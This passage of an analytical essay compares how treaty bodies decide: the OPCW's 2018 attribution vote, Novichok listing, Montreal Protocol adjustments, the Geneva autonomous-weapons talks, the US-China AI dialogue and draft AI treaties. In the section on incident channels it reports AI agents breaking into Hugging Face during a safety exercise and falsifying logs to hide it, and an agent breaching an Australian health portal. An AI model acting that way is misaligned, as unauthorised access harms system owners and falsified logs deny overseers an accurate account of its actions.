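Until 2018, inspectors from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention, could confirm that somebody had used chemical weapons but could not say who. From 2015, a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations investigated who was behind attacks in Syria, and it held the Syrian government responsible for four. The team's mandate then ran out, and renewing it would have needed the consent of Russia, Syria's main backer, which has a veto in the UN Security Council. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain proposed that the OPCW identify attackers itself. Eleven governments asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote.

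The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists the votes by country. Delegations from 152 members attended, and nine, including Russia and China, voted against the agenda. Opponents then proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. On 27 June the British proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with India and South Africa among those against. According to SIPRI, another 26 members abstained.

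The proposal easily won "the necessary two-thirds majority", according to DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018), but that is true only if abstentions do not count.

| 82 yes votes as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| The 106 yes and no votes | 77% |
| The 132 votes including abstentions | 62% |
| All 193 members | 42% |

Governments that abstained therefore made it easier for the supporters to win. With 82 votes in favour, the opponents needed 42 to block the proposal, and they would have reached that number if 18 of the 26 abstainers had voted no.

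The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria in cases that the earlier joint team had not reported on. It also allowed any other member investigating an attack on its own territory to ask for expert help in identifying those responsible. The vote came four weeks after the request for a special session.

The same text would have failed as a formal amendment, both because it received only 82 of the 97 votes needed and because 24 members voted against it. Its supporters relied instead on the Conference's existing power to decide any matter within the scope of the convention. Russia has never accepted this. Shulgin (2022), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, told the other members that attribution, or naming the attacker, contradicts the convention and that he could not accept any budget funding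 for it.

The supporters had the better case, because the convention already requires the Conference to review compliance, and it is hard to review compliance with a ban on chemical weapons without asking who used them. But the Russian argument has some force. If two thirds of the members can decide what counts as carrying out a treaty, they may obtain by an ordinary vote a change they could not have made under the amendment rule. A majority with a weaker case could have used the same procedure.

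The vote also ended the members' tradition of working by consensus. CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), an independent observer's daily reports from the meeting, describes the political damage from abandoning it. In November 2018 the five-yearly review of the convention ended without an agreed report, mainly because of the dispute over attribution. That month the members also had to vote on the OPCW's budget for the first time, according to The Moscow Times (2018). The Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that discord had spread from disputes such as Syria to the programme and budget.

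### How Novichok agents reached the list

The poison used in Salisbury was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. It was not on the convention's schedules, which list the chemicals subject to special monitoring. Using it as a weapon was already illegal because the convention bans using any toxic chemical to harm people. Adding it to the schedules would extend the monitoring without changing the ban, so the members could use the annex procedure.

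The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the dates of the main steps, and an OPCW (2020) note gives the date of the notification.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of chemicals | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the proposal | 59 |
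| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts it | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change binds all members | 600 |

Russia objected about five days before the 90-day period ended. If nobody had objected, the change would have become final in mid-April and could have taken effect in October 2019, about 360 days after the proposal. The objection delayed the change by roughly eight months. The delay could not have been much longer, because the convention required the Conference to decide at its next session.

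Russia made its own proposal, which covered five families of chemicals, including the one used in Salisbury. Many governments accepted four of the families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria. The Executive Council voted the proposal down in February 2019, but Burundi objected to the rejection, which sent this proposal to the Conference as well. Russia then revised the disputed part, and the United States and Britain welcomed the revision. In November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

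According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position after the others accepted its alternative. Such a trade can also break a deadlock in a consensus body, but here the governments could also vote. Russia knew that it could delay the Western proposal but probably not defeat it, since 82 governments had outvoted it the year before. The Western governments could probably have won a vote, but only with another public split. This one case doesn't prove that the possibility of a vote produced the deal, because the two lists already overlapped and Russia may have wanted its own additions enough to settle anyway.

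This proposal took more than 13 months from formal submission to adoption, compared with about ten for a proposal that succeeds in its first year at Wassenaar. But the change then became law on the same date for all 193 members, including the state that had objected.

### Counting silence as consent

The 90-day rule is a form of tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object beforehand. For the convention's annexes, a single objection stops the automatic approval. Governments also use tacit acceptance to change shipping rules at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

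How much tacit acceptance helps a change pass depends on how many objections are needed to block it. If each of 193 members independently had a 99% chance of staying silent, a change that one objection could block would pass about 14% of the time. If blocking the change required objections from a third of the members, it would almost always pass.

Even if a single objection can block a change, tacit acceptance avoids waiting years for governments with no strong view to ratify it, but a determined opponent can still block it. Counting silence as consent would not necessarily have saved the adapted treaty on conventional forces in Europe, because NATO's members were deliberately withholding ratification and could have objected instead.

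Tacit acceptance also puts the burden on opponents, who must notice a change, form a view and object openly before the deadline. Small governments with few specialists are the most likely to miss the deadline, and they may be bound by a rule that nobody in the country has studied.

### Ozone limits that a majority can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further than the chemical weapons treaty. A majority of its parties can change the main obligation, the limit on how much of a controlled chemical each country may produce or consume. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can make these "adjustments" based on regular assessments. They must receive each proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and they may vote only if every effort to reach consensus fails.

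A vote needs a two-thirds majority. The original text also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so that many small users could not impose cuts on a few large ones. A later amendment replaced this condition. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

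If 100 developing countries and 50 others take part, an adjustment needs 100 yes votes, including at least 51 from the developing countries and 26 from the others.

| Developing countries in favour (of 100) | Others in favour (of 50) | Total | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | No |
| 74 | 26 | 100 | Yes |
| 100 | 25 | 125 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | No |

In this example, 25 of the 50 richer countries can stop an adjustment that the other 125 parties support. No single country can stop it, although one could have under the original rule if it accounted for more than half of consumption.

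An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, normally six months after notification, under a provision quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Eight months is fast for a treaty change that no party may decline. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* also lists adjustments from 1997, 1999 and 2007. In 2007, the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of ozone-damaging chemicals. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, describes delegates praising the flexibility of all parties, which suggests that nobody had to force the decision.

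The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains that the parties can use this power only to adjust the schedule for chemicals already under control, and that amendments to the protocol follow a separate procedure. A government that joined could therefore see in advance which of its industries a later vote might affect.

This is still far more than nuclear powers have accepted. The equivalent in New START would have been a rule letting other states lower the 1,550-warhead limit by vote. One reason for the difference is probably that a state that dismantles warheads while a rival keeps them may become less safe, rather than just losing some business, as it might if it gave up a refrigerant that a rival kept making.

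### Taking away the offender's vote

In a consensus body, a state that has broken the rules can veto the response. In 1992 the European security conference addressed this by adopting "consensus minus one", which let the other states act without the offending state's consent.

Consensus minus one removes only the accused state's veto. In June 2018, Syria was one of 24 states that voted against giving the OPCW its new power. Under this rule, the members could have disregarded Syria's vote, but any of the other 23 could still have blocked the decision. The rule therefore works only against an offender that no other member will protect. It makes no sense between two parties, because excluding the accused leaves the accuser to decide alone.

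The OPCW went further in April 2021 and suspended Syria's voting rights for its repeated use of toxic gas. No member had lost its vote before. Russia called the suspension part of a Western plot, but The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, found that opponents did not outnumber supporters in any of the organisation's five regions.

The Executive Council gave Syria its vote back in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then Syria had opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria became more open only after President Assad fell in 2024, so the case is weak evidence that losing the vote changed its behaviour. Regaining the vote may have been a small additional reason for the new government to cooperate.

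A state loses little by being suspended where decisions pass by majority, since one vote in 193 rarely changes a result. In a consensus body, suspension would be a much stronger sanction because it would take away the state's veto. But members would also find it much harder to agree on, since any of them might one day be accused.

### Moving the decision to another forum

States can also get around a veto, without changing the consensus rule, by taking their proposal to a body that votes. In March 2013 a conference working by consensus failed to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote days later. The Assembly had also adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after consensus talks on it failed.

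A vote of this kind can adopt a treaty, but it does not oblige any government to join. If exporters with 60% of world arms sales stayed out of an arms trade treaty, it could cover at most 40% of sales, however large the majority that adopted it. Negotiators may also bring the veto back at a later stage by requiring certain named states to ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

The OPCW's 2018 decision changed forum in a different way. It moved the task of naming attackers in Syria from a team that depended on the Security Council to an organisation in which Russia had no veto. The decision's supporters did not need to persuade anyone to sign a new treaty. Russia and Syria were already members, inspectors were already at work, and members already owed budget contributions. Changing forum is much more effective when the new forum can act under a treaty that the opponents have already joined.

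### What outvoted powers do next

A great power that loses a vote can leave the agreement or ignore the result, and the majority can do little about it. In the theory of self-enforcing rules, this is the main reason sovereign states prefer unanimity. Russia's conduct after 2018 is a good test of this, because Russia repeatedly lost votes on a question it cared about.

Russia stayed in the OPCW and worked against the decision. In November 2018, the members voted 82 to 30 to reject an attempt to curb the new powers. A year later, Russia and its allies tried to block any budget that included money for the investigators, which could have left the agency unable to operate. The other members approved the budget by a large majority, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia fails to stop new Syria chemical weapons probe* (2019).

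Russia also withheld part of its dues. On the day of the budget vote, its ambassador said it had already paid everything except the share meant for attribution (TASS, *Russia refuses to finance OPCW's attributive mechanism*). In December 2023 the foreign ministry said Russia would keep withholding that share, according to the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2023). In October 2025 Russia was still arguing that the members had violated the convention in 2018 (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025).

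Syria could resist more directly because the investigators wanted to work on its territory. By November 2019, it had refused a visa to the head of the new team. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* had warned that the two countries might hamper investigations they had failed to prevent.

The majority at the OPCW won because it did not need Russia to do anything. The organisation's own staff could examine samples and name a culprit, and other members could pay for their work. A Wassenaar vote to control a new technology would depend on each government refusing licences to its own exporters. A majority can more easily impose a decision on an unwilling state when a common staff carries it out.

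But the 2018 vote exposed a Russian ally to investigation and left Russia's own obligations unchanged. The Novichok listing affected Russian interests more directly, and there the members accepted a revised Russian proposal instead of outvoting Russia again. The case is therefore good evidence that a majority can act over a great power's objection, but not that it can make a great power disarm.

Repeated defeats may also make membership less valuable to the loser. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it won 65 votes and needed 66. It won 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia stood for election each time, which suggests that it still wanted influence in the organisation.

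A government may vote for a decision and still not pay for carrying it out. The United States voted for the 2018 decision, but by October 2026 it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year, according to a chemical weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million or so was roughly two thirds of the €20 million the organisation was missing in November. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that the Director-General asked all divisions to pause operational activities from that date. The plans under review included deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities were preparing to destroy the weapons they had found.

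## How have consensus talks and bilateral talks on AI fared?

Governments have begun to negotiate about AI both in consensus bodies and bilaterally. In Geneva, the 128 parties to a weapons convention have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under a consensus rule. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

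### The autonomous weapons talks

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each strike. Once a person switches it on, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description, so that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Turkish broadcaster Anews explains that such a weapon need not use AI, but that AI can make its behaviour harder to predict. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, and governments disagree about whether to add new binding rules.

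States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. Adopting a new one requires consensus. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, says the convention last produced a new law on weapons 30 years ago. That leaves out a 2003 protocol, but that protocol mostly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

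A group of government experts, which did much of the preparatory work, agreed by consensus before November 2026 on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the parties start negotiating rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of the year.

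### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, which was supposed to assess the whole convention and decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics from before the final deal. Delegates continued in informal sessions and never held the formal review.

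*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he describes the sequence of drafts in specific terms.

| When | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
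| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" marked as disputed and weaker words beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
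| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

A clear majority supported the first version, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. The majority then gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States, and each Russian refusal in Geneva brought a weaker text. Russia still rejected the 2:00 text, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Under consensus, a state can refuse repeatedly without being left out of the deal, as the students with vetoes in the bargaining experiments could.

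The American position is less clear. Løvold's headline blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia had obstructed in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States hesitated to accept a binding treaty, and HeadTopics reports that it wanted any negotiation to last five years. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) lists the United States with Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

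Antena 3 lists China, Iran, Ukraine and most European states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, so China did not lead the opposition. According to the same article, Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement, which is hard to reconcile with its description of European and NATO support. France's proposal to mix binding and non-binding provisions may explain some of the confusion.

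These positions affect how much the consensus rule itself can be said to have held back the talks. If Russia had been the only objector, a rule that allowed one objector to be overruled would have produced a mandate to negotiate. But because the United States was also reluctant, such a rule might have achieved little.

### Two readings of the result

The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a protocol.

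Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said it showed that diplomacy among many states could still produce results in a deeply divided world. Both had worked for an agreement and had reason to defend it, but there was some progress, since the experts' previous mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument and they are now to write it.

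Critics think the parties have only gained time. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the parties had missed an opportunity, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The critics have the stronger case on binding rules. The experts must write the instrument by consensus, and turning it into a protocol would also need consensus, so Russia can object at both stages. It has already rejected milder words than "protocol". Still, the result keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, which may be useful if either government's policy changes by 2028.

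Russia fought hard against a new protocol even though it would not have been bound without its consent, since parties to the convention accept protocols individually. A likely motive was to prevent a rule that other states could hold up as the standard, which would make Russia's weapons look illegitimate even if they remained legal for Russia.

### The vote in New York

In October 2026, a month before the conference, 163 states backed a text calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. They did so in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly has 193 members and decides by vote, so the 30 that did not back the text could not block it.

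Even if all 30 states outside the 163 were parties to the convention, roughly three quarters of its 128 parties would still have supported negotiations. That is more than two thirds, yet the same group of states could not adopt the word "negotiate" in Geneva. This is gridlock in the sense used earlier, and the evidence for it is better than for any single item at Wassenaar, where outsiders do not know how the members would have voted.

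Some countries that support negotiations may not support a binding treaty, however. The Red Cross described the October text as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty at the conference. If all of them were parties, they would have at least 95 of 128 votes (74%), enough for a two-thirds majority, which requires 86. Governments may also find it easy to support a General Assembly text because it places no duties on them.

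Campaigners now want to move the negotiations to the General Assembly or to a process outside the UN, as states did with the Arms Trade Treaty and the ban on cluster munitions. Either route could produce a treaty, but several of the countries that build these weapons would probably not join it.

### What the United States and China agreed

The American and Chinese governments moved faster. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that their presidents had agreed during President Trump's visit to Beijing to hold talks on AI. The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks led by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls it the first dialogue under the trade consultations. The two countries had already held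 one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second while he was in office.

Five days after the New York session, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents, but they did not publish a joint text. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House version. Shenzhen News (2026) carries the Chinese government's list of eight outcomes from the visit, with AI seventh.

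| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term itself | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

"Super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it as a name for AI in general. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" even in its English version, so the difference in terms does not come from translation. The difference does little harm while the two governments only exchange views. If they ever had to notify each other of incidents, they would need a shared definition of what the duty covered, but at present each could cite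 its own text.

The United States and China also differ in their larger aims. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to continue the talks, and in the same answer stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. China can therefore present the talks as a step towards a global system, even though the United States presents them as an alternative to one.

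### What the channel leaves undefined

The White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but this leaves open which incidents meet that description.

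Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

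Two incidents in 2026 show how the choice of test affects which incidents are reported. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. The United States would have notified China under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's unless the damage was serious. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal. Read literally, Triolo's test would not cover that breach, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China, although China might well want to know about it.

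Which information the two governments would share is just as uncertain. A useful warning might have to identify the model and the weakness it exploited, and state whether the developer had stopped it. Those details could also help a rival attack. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect such information. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with monitoring in their theory of arms control.

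A government also cannot report an incident it has not heard about. Triolo argues that each country would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other. The governments would also need technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither has named an office to run the channel. The Treasury and He Lifeng's team lead the talks, but trade negotiators are an unlikely choice to handle an urgent call about an out-of-control AI program. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident involved the command of nuclear weapons, the message should quickly reach both leaders.

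### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, before their three-way meeting with Putin. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no details.

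The formal dialogue was a separate event. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed its next round for 27 November. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or what they agreed.

The most specific claim to come out of Shenzhen was Bessent's statement to CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

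Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said once that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" and once that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a general ordered an attack and released 500 drones that each chose their own targets, the second version would permit this because a human launched the operation, but the first would seem to forbid it. Delegates in Geneva were arguing about this kind of weapon that week.

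This overlap allows the fairest comparison between consensus and bilateral talks, because both dealt with human control over weapons and the United States took part in both. In Geneva, American delegates mentioned the presidents' discussion of human control but would not commit to a binding treaty. Neither the 128 parties nor the two presidents produced a binding rule. American reluctance to accept one helps explain both outcomes, regardless of the number of parties.

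### Judging both by the same measures

| | Autonomous weapons talks | US-China AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | More than ten years to reach a mandate to write an instrument | About four months from agreeing to talk to announcing a channel |
| New limits on AI | None | None |
| Verification | None | None |
| Who can stop progress | Any of 128 parties | Either government |
| Effect of a quarrel between two members | The mandate continues, but a text may be blocked | Talks and channel may both stop |

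The bilateral talks have moved much faster, but they attempted much less. The Geneva delegates were arguing over whether to start work on rules for weapons that armies already want to use. Bessent and He needed only to agree to keep talking and to open a line of communication, and they left the difficult definitions for later. Four months would be a poor guide to how long they would need to negotiate limits on military AI.

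The AI channel also does much less than a treaty like New START, with its ceilings and inspections. It sets no limits and gives neither government a right to check what the other reports. The closest nuclear equivalents are the American and Russian agreements on missile launch warnings, but even those specify the event that requires a warning.

Such a channel could still be useful, because a government that receives a quick explanation of an accidental cyberattack is less likely to treat it as deliberate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the present relationship may not allow much more than September's limited results, though he also sees value in each side understanding the risks better.

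The Geneva talks are better protected against a political rupture, because no single government can end them. They continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the experts' new mandate runs to 2028. But they are exposed to obstruction, as in November, when one delegation stopped the formal review of the whole convention.

The US-China talks have so far survived one dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, but the presidents still met. Bessent said afterwards that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use.

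There are good reasons to doubt that this will last. China did not continue its nuclear talks with the United States after 2023, citing arms sales to Taiwan. The missile-warning agreements outlived New START partly because they were legally separate from it, whereas the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations and could stop if they collapsed. The trade truce comes up for extension on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

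## What would this mean for the design of an AI agreement?

Any limit on AI that governments agree will apply to a technology that changes much faster than missiles or machine tools. A common measure of that change is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the horizon at 80% success doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At that pace, while governments spend m months on a decision, the horizon grows by a factor of:

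2^(m/4)

### How far AI moves while states decide

The table applies this formula to procedures from the earlier cases. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, which is closer to the average for 2019 to 2025.

| Procedure | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU revision of its AI chip threshold, from commitment to legal force | 7 | 3-fold | 2-fold |
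| Ozone adjustment, from adoption to legal force | 8 | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| One annual list cycle at Wassenaar | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| Novichok listing, from proposal to legal force | 20 | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| New START, from first goals to legal force | 22 | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| Three annual cycles at Wassenaar | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |

These figures are extrapolations, and the measure behind them has reached its limit. METR, the research group that devised it, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and one of Anthropic's models had already reached that level. METR also did not consider its June figures for a newer model robust. The tasks mostly involve software and have a clear test of success, so a longer horizon does not mean that a model has improved equally at everything else. An index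 by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests, has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. AI is therefore still improving quickly, but nobody can say with confidence that the four-month doubling continues.

A treaty's drafters need to know how quickly a particular limit goes out of date, and for that there is a more direct estimate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft bans any training run, the computation that creates or improves a model, above 10^24 arithmetic operations. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability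 to a third each year. After t years, a run at the unchanged limit would therefore be worth as much as an older run of:

10^24 × 3^t

After one year the limit is three times looser in practice, and after three years it is 27 times looser. To stay equally strict, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations within three years. The draft also exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, from monitoring. By the same arithmetic, that exemption would have to shrink to about half of one chip over the same period, and inspectors would have to look for ordinary computers. This is the main reason Scher and his co-authors would also restrict research on algorithms, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

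A yearly revision could probably keep such a limit useful, but a three-year wait could not.

### What the proposals lay down

The MIRI draft has the most detailed rules. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement. A technical body below it employs specialists and updates the thresholds. Other countries can join the agreement but have no vote on the Council. Article III states that "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

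| Matter | Who decides | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, in any member country | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| An urgent change to a threshold | The head of the technical body | The change lapses after 30 days at the latest |
| An amendment to the main text | The Council | The text stays the same |
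| A finding that a member broke the rules | The Council | No finding |

In this table, the same two vetoes favour restriction in one case and permission in the other. If the inspectors disagree about a training run, nobody trains the model, but if the Council disagrees about an urgent cut in the threshold, the old, looser limit returns after a month. The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens by default in a deadlock, and drafters can choose that default separately from the voting rule.

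The draft does not make clear whether the Council must approve changes to definitions or can only veto them. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, while under Article XIV it "may change" definitions subject to veto. One government could block a change by staying silent if the Council has to approve it, but not if the Council can only veto it. Article III also sets no procedure or criteria for adding members to the Council.

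Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them, without ratification. This makes the draft quick to revise, but two governments could rewrite the obligations of every other member. The other members may attend a review conference every three years and send recommendations, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt". American senators might also object, since the limits on New START's commission existed to stop a president from rewriting a treaty without the Senate.

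Article XV reads, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." A state may leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under New START, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other members could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force if it tried to build the banned systems. Leaving is meant to be hard, but that could well put governments off joining, and Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

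*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system much closer to the one used for aviation safety. An international organisation would audit each country's regulation of civilian AI and certify the countries that meet a common standard. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically to a violator, and a government that wanted to spare it would have to act to stop them.

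To keep powerful states in the organisation, Trager and his co-authors suggest weighted votes, permanent seats on the board, or consensus, which they think gives powerful states more influence in practice. They do not settle on one voting rule, but they want the board to include both leading AI states and others. In 2023 they used 10^24 operations as an example of the threshold above which a developer should need a licence. The MIRI draft, two years later, would make training above that same threshold illegal.

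Wasil and colleagues are much less specific about AI. They suggest either a US-China agreement that borrows from START or a wider one that gives leading AI states permanent seats or extra decision-making power. They also stress the need for technical staff who can follow new developments. They give no voting threshold, length of term or exit rule for either agreement, so it is unclear from their proposal how an AI agreement would avoid the failures they describe.

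### Start with the committed or with the capable?

Political scientists argued for starting small long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged the assumption that an agreement cannot have both many members and demanding rules. They argued that states can achieve more if the most cooperative ones begin alone and admit others later, rather than letting reluctant states help write the rules from the start.

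Suppose five states score limits on AI from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the strictest), and their ideal levels are 80, 70, 60, 30 and 20. Each accepts any level that is closer to its ideal than 0 is. If all five negotiate together under consensus, the level cannot exceed 40, because the state at 20 prefers no limit to anything higher. If the three strictest states start alone, they can settle on 70. The state at 30 would then join only if membership brought an extra benefit, such as access to chips, worth at least 10 points, because 70 is 10 points further from its ideal than 0 is. Once it joined, the founders could use the consensus rule to veto any attempt to lower the limit, whereas at Wassenaar consensus kept strict limits from being adopted.

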